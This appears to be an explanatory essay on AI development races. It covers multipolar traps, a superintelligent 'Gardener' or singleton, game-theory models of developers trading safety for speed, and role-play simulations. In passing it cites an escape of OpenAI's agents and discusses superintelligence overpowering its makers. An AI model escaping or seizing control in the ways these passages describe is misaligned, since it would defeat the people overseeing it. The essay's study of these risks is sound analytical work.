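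Alexander argued that physical limits protect people when cruelty is inefficient. Starved and exhausted slaves produce less, so an owner gains by treating them somewhat better. He thought slavery in the American South was an exception that made no economic sense. Ricón answered that economic historians, following Robert Fogel, think it was efficient. If so, this restraint was weak even before modern technology. Alexander imagined future owners who would keep slaves working with stimulant drugs and track them by satellite. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Armstrong's post, made the same argument from biology. Polar bears have thick fur because the Arctic is cold, and if it became warm, the fur would be a useless burden that evolution would remove. Some of what people value in themselves may likewise be an adaptation to limits that technology will remove.

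Utility maximization works through customers and voters. A coffee plantation has to please its buyers, so it has a reason not to poison them. That reason disappears if it discovers a toxic pesticide that raises yields and that buyers can't detect. Ricón said independent laboratories and lawsuits would eventually deal with this, though he admitted that it is hard to sue poor farmers in another country. One of Armstrong's readers was less confident that the information would come out, and noted that the American food industry had lobbied for laws against filming farm animals. Armstrong observed that such laws are themselves a product of coordination, so coordination can help one group mislead another. If robots did all the work, plantations would no longer have to please workers either, and people without wages would have nothing to spend.

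Technology makes agreements easier to reach, but Alexander worried that people could also use it to build markets that no government could trace or stop. He also pointed out that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would by definition have more power than everyone else combined, so nobody could force it to keep an agreement.

Armstrong also questioned whether competition consumes a value completely. If the best strategy for a political party is 80% empty talk and 20% substance, competition will push parties to that mixture and hold them there. Alexander's wording allows for this, since he wrote only of values that competitors can trade away. A commenter replied that keeping some values would be little comfort to a society overrun by one that had given up everything for conquest.

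### The Gardener

Alexander foresaw two possible ends if nothing changed. A badly designed superintelligence might convert everything into some arbitrary product, such as paperclips. Or emulated human minds might compete until they had edited out art, love and perhaps consciousness. That would leave what Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children", a thriving economy with nobody there to enjoy it.

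Scott Alexander considered smaller remedies and rejected them. A king with no rivals at home need not sacrifice anything to keep his position, but he may turn out to be a tyrant like Stalin, and he still has to compete with other kings. A community that bans dangerous research within its own territory remains exposed to foreign armies, diseases and economic competition. Ordinary governments consist of people competing for jobs and status, so they fall into traps of their own. Alexander concluded that the only way out was to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and he thought a superintelligence could be that Gardener.

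The philosopher Joe Carlsmith identified this Gardener with what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent threats to its supremacy. He noted that by the end of the essay, Alexander seems willing to run a substantial risk of a Stalin. He also listed factual questions that the argument leaves open, such as how much of a disadvantage goodness is and how well minds more intelligent than ours would coordinate without a ruler.

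Ricón hoped instead for a world with many centres of governance and some altruism, and thought this would be easier than building a superintelligence and then making it good. He is right about the lake example, because a court that can fine all thousand farmers removes the temptation to cheat without owning the farms or deciding anything else about the farmers' lives. Extending this to the whole world is harder, because somebody has to be able to fine the most powerful competitor. Carlsmith describes a singleton as a world order coordinated enough to avoid such traps, which could cover an enforceable treaty as well as a single ruler. So even if Alexander is right that the rules must bind everyone, it doesn't follow that one mind must make them all.

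Neither critic claimed to have refuted Alexander's fears about superintelligence. Mowshowitz conceded that the defences that have worked so far would not hold against superintelligence, and Ricón set both it and the ems aside as problems for later. But the essay's remedy, a superintelligent Gardener that shares human values, is also vulnerable to a multipolar trap. Developers competing to build the first superintelligence have the same reason to cut corners as everyone else in such a trap, and they could sacrifice the care needed to make a Gardener share human values.

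## Formal models of an AI race

Before Alexander wrote his essay, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled mathematically how developers might sacrifice care to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) assumes that the first team to build a truly powerful AI would gain enormously, and calculates how much safety each team would give up to be that team. It appeared first as an Oxford technical report and then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Many later models keep its trade-off between safety and speed but change other assumptions.

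### How much safety the leader can afford

Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's level of safety.

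A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*. If the follower wins with a level just below that, its AI has about an *s* − *Δ* chance of working, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore won't try to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *Δ*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ* is larger than *e*.

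With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The follower would take that risk because a rival's success is worth nothing to it, so it prefers a nearly 20% chance of its own success. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

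Armstrong and his co-authors then averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might draw. They compared three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Know nobody's | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
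| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions, so a higher *µ* makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking. Raising *µ* or lowering enmity always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, with *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

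The effect of information surprised the three researchers. A team that knows nothing about capabilities gains little from cutting its safety slightly, because the cut will probably not change who wins. A follower that knows it is only just behind can be sure that a small cut will put it in front, and the leader has to guard against this. In the model, total ignorance is therefore always the safest case. But companies that test their own models and publish the scores know their own capabilities, so the relevant comparison for them is between the last two columns, where teams know either only their own capability or everyone's. Which of these is safer varies by row. In the third row, teams that know everyone's capability are safer.

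These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or *µ* for real companies. The teams race because they mind losing and because safety lowers their scores. If either stops being true, every team chooses complete safety. A partial change helps too. If safety took away only half as many points, the leader in the first example could double its safety from 0.3 to 0.6.

The teams also choose only once, so none of them can see a rival cutting corners and respond.

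### Safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2019) replaces teams that calculate their best strategy with a population of developers who copy strategies that have earned high payoffs. Safe developers give up some payoff in every round to take precautions, and they move at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. The first developer to complete a fixed number of rounds wins a large prize, and developers who finish together share it.

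For example, suppose the prize is 100, unsafe developers are twice as fast as safe ones, and the cost of safety is small enough relative to the prize to ignore. Payoffs are measured as winnings per round, so a developer that needs half the time wins at twice the rate. Over the time a safe developer needs to finish, two safe developers competing with each other earn 50 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 200 multiplied by its probability of avoiding disaster, while the safe one finishes too late and earns nothing.

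| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | Two safe developers | Unsafe one against a safe one | Two unsafe developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 each | 120 | 60 each |
| 60% | 50 each | 80 | 40 each |
| 80% | 50 each | 40 | 20 each |
| 90% | 50 each | 20 | 10 each |

If half the population is safe, a safe developer earns 25 on average. An unsafe one averages 90 in the first row, 60 in the second, 30 in the third and 15 in the last, so unsafe development spreads in all but the last. In the first row this does the developers no harm, because two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. In the second and third rows they would all earn more if everyone were safe, but they become unsafe by copying whoever earns more. More generally, if unsafe developers are *v* times as fast, this conflict arises when the chance of disaster lies between 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*), a range that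 *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) restates. If unsafe developers are twice as fast, the range is 50% to 83%.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) concludes that regulation is needed only in this middle range, and that punishing every unsafe developer can suppress useful innovation. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. If an unsafe system also harms the public, a 40% chance of disaster could be intolerable even though the developers gain overall.

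The race arises because a large prize is close enough for speed to decide who wins it. When the prize is many rounds away, it adds less to each round's earnings, so the running costs and income of ordinary business matter more.

### When safety becomes cheaper

In both models, safety slows developers down. Research into reducing this slowdown therefore seems an obvious remedy, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it always helps. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three co-authors examined this idea in a 2022 working paper on the trade-off between safety and performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* has users imagine a breakthrough, known to every company and government, that makes many but not all AI systems safe with little loss of performance. Users then consider whether this would make AI systems safer.

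Advances in technical safety might not make AI development safer, because developers can use them to build more capable systems. If more capable systems are also more dangerous, a technique that halves the risk of any given system leaves the risk unchanged when developers respond by building systems that would otherwise have been twice as risky. Drivers do the same when they speed up because they have better brakes. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough by itself, and that how people deploy and govern its results also matters. Safety advances would reduce the risk if developers couldn't turn them into capability, or if safety work improved a product so much that nobody wanted to skip it.

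*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) applies the same trade-off to the price of computing power. In its model, developers divide a budget between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. The paper warns that government subsidies for the more careful developers do not reliably promote safety when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

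### More firms, and a race that pays nobody

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry whose fixed resources are split among firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

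Their model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still be rational because a firm that drops out remains exposed to a catastrophe that its rivals may cause. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan similarly examines why the United States and China are speeding up when standard investment theory recommends waiting if the outcome is very uncertain. Tan models them as players who each want to move first but share an existential risk.

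Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer could improve outcomes in some environments. These remedies work by changing how many firms compete, what resources they have or how they divide those resources.

### Rivals who can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models developers who make decisions throughout the race instead of only once. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, a firm that stops late enough knows its rival will stop too, because the rival would risk more than it would gain by going on alone. In every equilibrium, both firms therefore stop by the time the yearly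 risk of disaster equals the yearly rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.

Competing firms can stop very late. In one hypothetical case, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, while its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 10% a year and doubles annually. Both firms stop after about 2.3 years, when the risk has reached 50% a year. By then, there is a 44% chance that disaster has already struck. Both would do better if they agreed to stop a year earlier, when that chance is 19%. Without an agreement they carry on, because neither counts the damage that its own progress does to the other's profits.

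The problem is worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival finds out, and if that takes long enough, both may race until disaster strikes. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples the hazard rate is 1, so if the rates are yearly, disaster comes after an average of one year of racing. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. This suggests that delay alone is a weak obstacle to stopping when the danger is that great and each firm is sure the other is rational.

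Distrust is a much bigger one. In the same example, suppose a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If news of a stop takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive, the two can still stop together at the outset, although racing is also an equilibrium. If it takes one year, they always race, because a firm loses little by continuing until its rival has demonstrably stopped, so each waits for the other. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile again, because a rational rival will follow soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues had also found that better information can be dangerous, but for a different reason, which is that it lets a follower see how little safety it must give up to win.

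These results also require that stopping ends the danger. If the AI that firms have already built remains dangerous even if they stop, their decision depends on how fast the risk is growing. A severe but steady danger would not end the race, since the firms would face it whether or not they stopped.

### Racing or pacing

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, removes this restriction. In its model, safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed, and disaster threatens only when the most capable AI is ahead of what safety research can support. Firms can race, pause, or keep level with safety research. Keeping level is a form of pacing, the 2026 term for deliberately limiting how fast AI advances without stopping it entirely.

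Which equilibria exist depends on how dangerous it is for AI to get ahead of safety research. Suppose racing raises a firm's profits at 20% a year and a rival's racing lowers them at 10%. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of it. If that risk is below 5% a year, lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because a firm would rather pace for a while even if its rival never slowed.

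The lower figure is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of pacing, and the upper figure is the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. Both shrink as safety research speeds up. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the lower figure would fall to 1% and the upper to 2%, because pacing would then reduce the firms' growth much less.

Only the middle range is a trap for the firms. Both would prefer pacing there, but a firm that slows down against a rival committed to racing only loses its lead. Below 5%, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants both to slow down. The public may have good reason to want a slowdown, because the model counts a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they cared about the wider harm.

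Secrecy matters mainly in the same middle range of risk. AI companies usually have more capable models internally than they have released, and a firm could use this delay to build a lead before its rival noticed. In the example, with a risk of 7.5% a year and firms that discount future profits at 30% a year, pacing survives only if firms can hide progress for less than about two years and eight months. Below 5%, pacing fails even if firms release models immediately, and above 10% it survives any delay. Whether hidden models are a serious obstacle therefore depends on the size of the risk, which developers disagree about.

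*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience for profits, risk that falls on others, and the contest itself. This distinction is useful because a developer with no rivals could still be impatient and careless of the public, which is easy to miss when a race is described as something rivals do to each other. Competition between states need not produce a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

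### What people do when they play

Equations give the best move for a player who understands the game, but real people may play differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this by having people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. The follower in *Racing to the Precipice* also chooses less safety than the leader, but it always loses when capabilities are public, so its recklessness never causes a disaster. A real company that fell behind and took more risks, however, might overtake the leader or cause a disaster.

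*Intelligence Rising* is a richer exercise, in which players act as leaders of governments and technology companies. It grew out of role-plays that its designers described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

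Typically, four teams represent the United States, China and two companies. Each turn, they choose policies and AI research projects, and they can keep either secret. If a team deploys radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, a dice roll determines whether the AI is safe.

The companies usually raced, and almost always did so when all research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave a team about to deploy transformative AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever took it, even though many players knew about AI risks and had talked about them during the game.

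Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players did better when states coordinated early, or when they paused development well before the most advanced systems were within reach.

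Several teams often finished on the same final turn, which departs from Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that only the winner's AI matters. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to spoil the outcome, however careful the other teams were. If three teams each had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three were safe would be 51%.

But the designers built part of the race into the rules. They gave the teams victory conditions, made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and set up the game so that companies would run ahead unless governments acted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss. A team can also break a promise on its final turn without being punished in later turns, whereas real companies expect to keep dealing with one another.

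The evidence is also subjective, because three of the game's creators ran the sessions, judged the players' moves and then wrote up their own recollections. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and at least 39 of the games included someone working or training in AI development or governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the game as mainly a teaching tool.

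The players' refusal to delay is still striking, because they understood the danger better than most people do. But a player who deploys an unsafe AI loses only a game, and may well be curious to see how the dice fall. The players' readiness to break agreements is better evidence of what a treaty would need. Facilitators told the teams how easy it would be to cheat, based on how much effort the teams had put into verification. In the few games with an agreement, that effort was usually too small to prevent cheating.

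## What kind of collective problem an AI race is

Anyone who models an AI race has to make an assumption about who suffers when an unsafe system fails. In Han and colleagues' model of a population of developers, only the developer who took the risk loses, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model every team does. Such assumptions determine what the developers have in common, and whether their situation is closer to Hardin's tragedy of the commons or to a stag hunt.

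### What the developers share

If an AI race is a tragedy of the commons, there must be a shared resource that the competitors overuse, as herders overgraze a common pasture. Chips, electricity and staff are poor candidates. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) noted in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers. But a company that hires a researcher keeps her from its rivals, so her work is a private good that companies bid for in an ordinary market.

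Safety from catastrophe is a better candidate. If nobody loses control of a very powerful system, everyone benefits, including developers who did nothing to prevent such a loss, and one person's safety does not reduce anyone else's. Safety is therefore a public good rather than a common-pool resource. Hardin's reasoning still partly applies, because a developer who skips a precaution keeps the whole saving but bears only some of the added danger. But developers cannot divide safety into shares, as the villagers of Törbel could with their grazing. They could only divide up something that affects safety, such as the computing power each may use.

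Public trust and the goodwill of regulators are more like a pasture, because all the companies could lose them after a disaster at one. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counted the escape of OpenAI's agents among the causes of a broad shift in public opinion in 2026. But a company can also earn trust of its own, and trust is worth more to the developers than to the public. If an accident destroys that trust and legislators respond with strict rules, the developers lose a shared asset, while everyone else may be safer. Companies that want to protect the industry's reputation have reason to prevent accidents, but also to hide them.

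The remaining candidate is time to prepare. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers may have to slow down so that society has time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". By the usual definitions this time too is a public good, even though developers seem to use it up, because a month's delay before a dangerous capability arrives gives the same month to every hospital, bank and government. It is an unusual public good because the fastest developer can use it up for everyone.

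### Sums and weakest links

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the amount. For example, if each family on a low-lying island maintains the sea wall on its own land, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how well the wall protects everyone. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several missile-defense batteries fire at one missile and a single hit is enough.

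The rule for how contributions combine changes how tempting it is to free ride. Suppose four families would each gain 4 from a complete sea wall, and each stretch costs its owner 2. If each stretch adds its own share of protection, it brings every family a benefit of 1, so nobody builds, because building costs 2 and returns 1. If any gap lets the sea in, a family whose three neighbours have built gains 2 by building and nothing by free riding. But if any neighbour hasn't built, the family loses 2 by building, because the wall will fail anyway. The same costs and benefits produce a prisoner's dilemma under the first rule and a stag hunt under the second.

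Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts. Their subjects moved in sequence, which probably made matching a partner's contribution easier than it would be for developers who see only part of what their rivals do.

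Different AI risks follow different rules. Losing control of a system that could harm the whole world is close to the weakest-link case, since one such failure is enough. The time left to prepare is also close to that case if a single developer can introduce a dangerous capability however slowly the others go. Fraud and job losses are closer to a sum, because each developer that holds back reduces the total harm somewhat. A method of controlling AI that one laboratory discovers and publishes is a best-shot case, in which each laboratory is tempted to let another pay for the research.

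Even weakest-link cases are seldom pure, because an unsafe system may happen not to fail. Suppose two developers' systems fail independently and either failure would be a catastrophe. If a rival's system has a 90% chance of being safe, a developer who raises its own chance from 50% to 90% raises the chance that both are safe from 45% to 81%. If the rival is reckless and its system has only a 20% chance of being safe, the same work still helps, but much less, raising the joint chance from 10% to 18%.

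If the first superintelligence can stop or defeat any that come later, as *Racing to the Precipice* in effect assumed, only the winner's care matters, and a careful company has a good argument for staying in front. But if a loser's unsafe system can still cause a catastrophe, winning the race doesn't protect anyone from it.

### How the chance of disaster changes the game

Most people who worry about an AI race agree that all developers would be better off if they all held back. They disagree about what a developer would do if it knew its rivals were holding back. A developer that would rather win with an unsafe system than have safety without winning would race anyway, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If an unsafe win is a loss for the winner too, the developer would hold back, and the game is a stag hunt.

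In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts uses a set of payoffs to show how the game changes. She imagines two players who may each build a powerful AI, which lowers the builder's payoff by 1. If only one builds and the AI is safe, the builder takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. If neither builds, both get 0. Grace works through a 50% chance of disaster, and the other rows are calculated from the same payoffs.

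| Chance of disaster | Builds alone | Holds back while the other builds | Both build | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −10 | −2 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | −1 | −10 | −6 each | Stag hunt |
| 95% | −10 | −10 | −10.5 each | No reason to build |

At 10%, building is better whatever the other player does. This changes at 45%, where building alone is worth 0. At 50%, building alone loses 1, so each player would rather hold back if the other does, but a player who expects the other to build should build too. Above 90%, holding back is better even if the other player builds.

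A stag hunt can still end badly. If the chance of disaster is 50%, holding back is the better choice only if a player is at least 80% sure the other will too. The threshold is this high because being left behind is as bad as the disaster.

The 45% threshold depends on Grace's invented stakes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general one. If disaster is *m* times as bad as winning is good, and the cost of building is small enough to ignore, building while a rival holds back is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 1/(1 + *m*). That is 50% if the two are equally large, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because the rival is holding back. The fear of being beaten therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though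 it can make trust harder.

The post adds that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so they should regard the race as a stag hunt if they think disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader questioned that ratio, suggesting that for some decision-makers, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A person with that hope might value winning very highly, so the number of lives at risk does not by itself determine the ratio.

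Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly find that a race between two countries can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Suppose that arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second 20, and that a country that does not accelerate has a 25% chance of beating one that does. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth 20, a quarter of the difference of 80 between arriving first and second. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected loss from the added danger is below 20, and a stag hunt if it is above 20.

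In their model, both countries face the full danger as soon as either accelerates. A country whose rival has accelerated therefore adds no danger by joining in, and should do so however great the danger is. Under this weakest-link rule, restraint is worthwhile only while the other country also holds back, just as a family has reason to maintain its sea wall only while its neighbour's wall has no gap.

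### Chicken and deadlock

The race is a game of chicken only if each developer would rather be beaten than race a rival who will not stop. That can happen if two racing developers are much more dangerous than one. Suppose Grace's payoffs still apply, except that losing to a safe winner is only as bad as −5, and the chance of disaster is 20% with one builder and 70% with two racing. Building alone is then worth 5, holding back while the other builds is worth −6, and both building is worth −8 each. Each developer wants to be the only builder but should give way to a rival who is certain to go ahead. A public vow never to slow down becomes useful because it can make the rival give way, but if both developers make one, they get the worst result.

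*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, suggests that this could arise if two states had each developed a superintelligence but not yet released it, without knowing whether it was safe. According to the essay, such moments should be rare because developers usually have many chances to coordinate along the way. That may be too reassuring, since a developer can commit itself gradually by borrowing and building data centres, which makes it harder to give way later.

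Roussel and colleagues found a related pattern between states in unequal positions. In their model, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses runs none but may still win later. Suppose that a loser gets nothing, and that the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states race or both pause, but only 62% when it pauses and the other races. If catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader still does best to pause, but the other state does best to race. If it is four times as bad, both pause. In the first case, the leader's pause means that any risk of catastrophe comes from the other state, which has less reason to be careful.

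The Yale essay also discusses deadlock, where both sides prefer racing together to holding back together. In a deadlock, the developers have no collective problem to solve among themselves, and the case for slowing them down rests on harm to everybody else. Fudenberg and Koh's firms were in this position at low levels of risk. Martin noted that AI stocks fell in September 2026, after the heads of rival companies had all called for a slowdown. If investors expected even a joint slowdown to cost the companies money, the companies may be closer to deadlock than their leaders' statements suggest. This evidence is weak, since a slowdown would also hurt firms that sell to AI developers.

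### Whether the dilemma has been shown

A company that slows down alone risks defeat in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so that risk is not enough to make the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", as Axios called it. Martin wrote that the companies seem to see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" because neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. If both would slow down with that assurance, however, they are in a stag hunt.

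Developers are visibly racing, but that does not settle the question either, because players in both games race when they expect their rivals to. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares her position to telling a room of chess champions that they are not at a chess tournament. She does not dispute that companies are going fast, but she denies that this is clearly good for them, even in selfish terms.

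One of her earlier models leads to the same conclusion. A player divides its effort between safety and speed while its opponent puts everything into speed. Full safety reduces the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, and half of its safety work also benefits the opponent. An unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The player does best by working only on safety, though many people would expect racing to be the right choice, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. The result depends on the winner using the loser's safety work, which a hurried rival might not do. Grace thinks the models are probably not very good, and concludes only that the right speed is far from obvious.

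In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) try to refute the case for racing on its own assumptions. The case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act to survive. If so, they argue, a state that saw its rival about to succeed would have reason to attack the rival's data centres. A system able to overpower every army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. To gain such a lead, it would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving them little time to learn how to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge could overturn democracy at home.

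Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will, whereas Grace's players needed to be 80% sure. The threshold is lower because Katzke and Futerman assume that mutual restraint is far better than any kind of race. That assumption also explains their confidence that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

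On the stag hunt account, a state might sometimes build a superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival will take the 10% risk. This still fits a stag hunt, because the choice depends on what the United States expects China to do. If inspections lowered the chance of China building one to below 10%, the United States would hold back.

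Katzke and Futerman argue that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or upheaval at home would make both states prefer that neither builds. This step from danger to restraint is a weaker part of their argument. In Grace's game, the players still face a prisoner's dilemma with a 10% chance of disaster, which is not negligible. The conclusion follows more easily under Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states care only about survival. But a leader who wants dominance abroad, or who expects to be one of the few people in charge, may see as a prize something that they count as a danger.

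### Talk of a race

What people say about a race matters more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. A player in a prisoner's dilemma races whatever the rival intends, so claims about the rival's intentions change nothing. In a stag hunt, a player who is persuaded that the rival is racing will race too, which gives the rival a good reason to race even if it wasn't doing so before.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore examined the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, but warned that racing could increase the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. In later work ÓhÉigeartaigh called the story of a race with China for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written in 2026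 by one of his co-authors, gives the evidence for this view.

Much of that evidence concerns what American companies gained from the story. According to the article, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead.

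The article also notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not tried to centralise computing power either, which a state-led project would probably require. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, which came with more than $53 billion of investment. The evidence is therefore stronger against a race led by the Chinese state than against one among companies, and it has little bearing on how hard American developers compete with one another.

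An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that the race metaphor fits military AI poorly because there is no finish line, capabilities keep accumulating, and rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. If that is right, being first is worth less than the metaphor implies. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a smaller prize for being first makes a stag hunt more likely.

### Players who disagree about the danger

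All these games are harder to classify when the players disagree about the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers and benefits, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. But real beliefs vary widely. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

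Suppose one of Grace's players believes the chance of disaster is 10%, the other believes it is 50%, and each knows what the other thinks. The optimist is in a prisoner's dilemma and will build whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist is in a stag hunt, so it would hold back if the optimist did. Because the optimist will build, the pessimist expects to lose 10 by holding back and 6 by building. It therefore builds too, even though it thinks its AI has a 50% chance of destroying them both.

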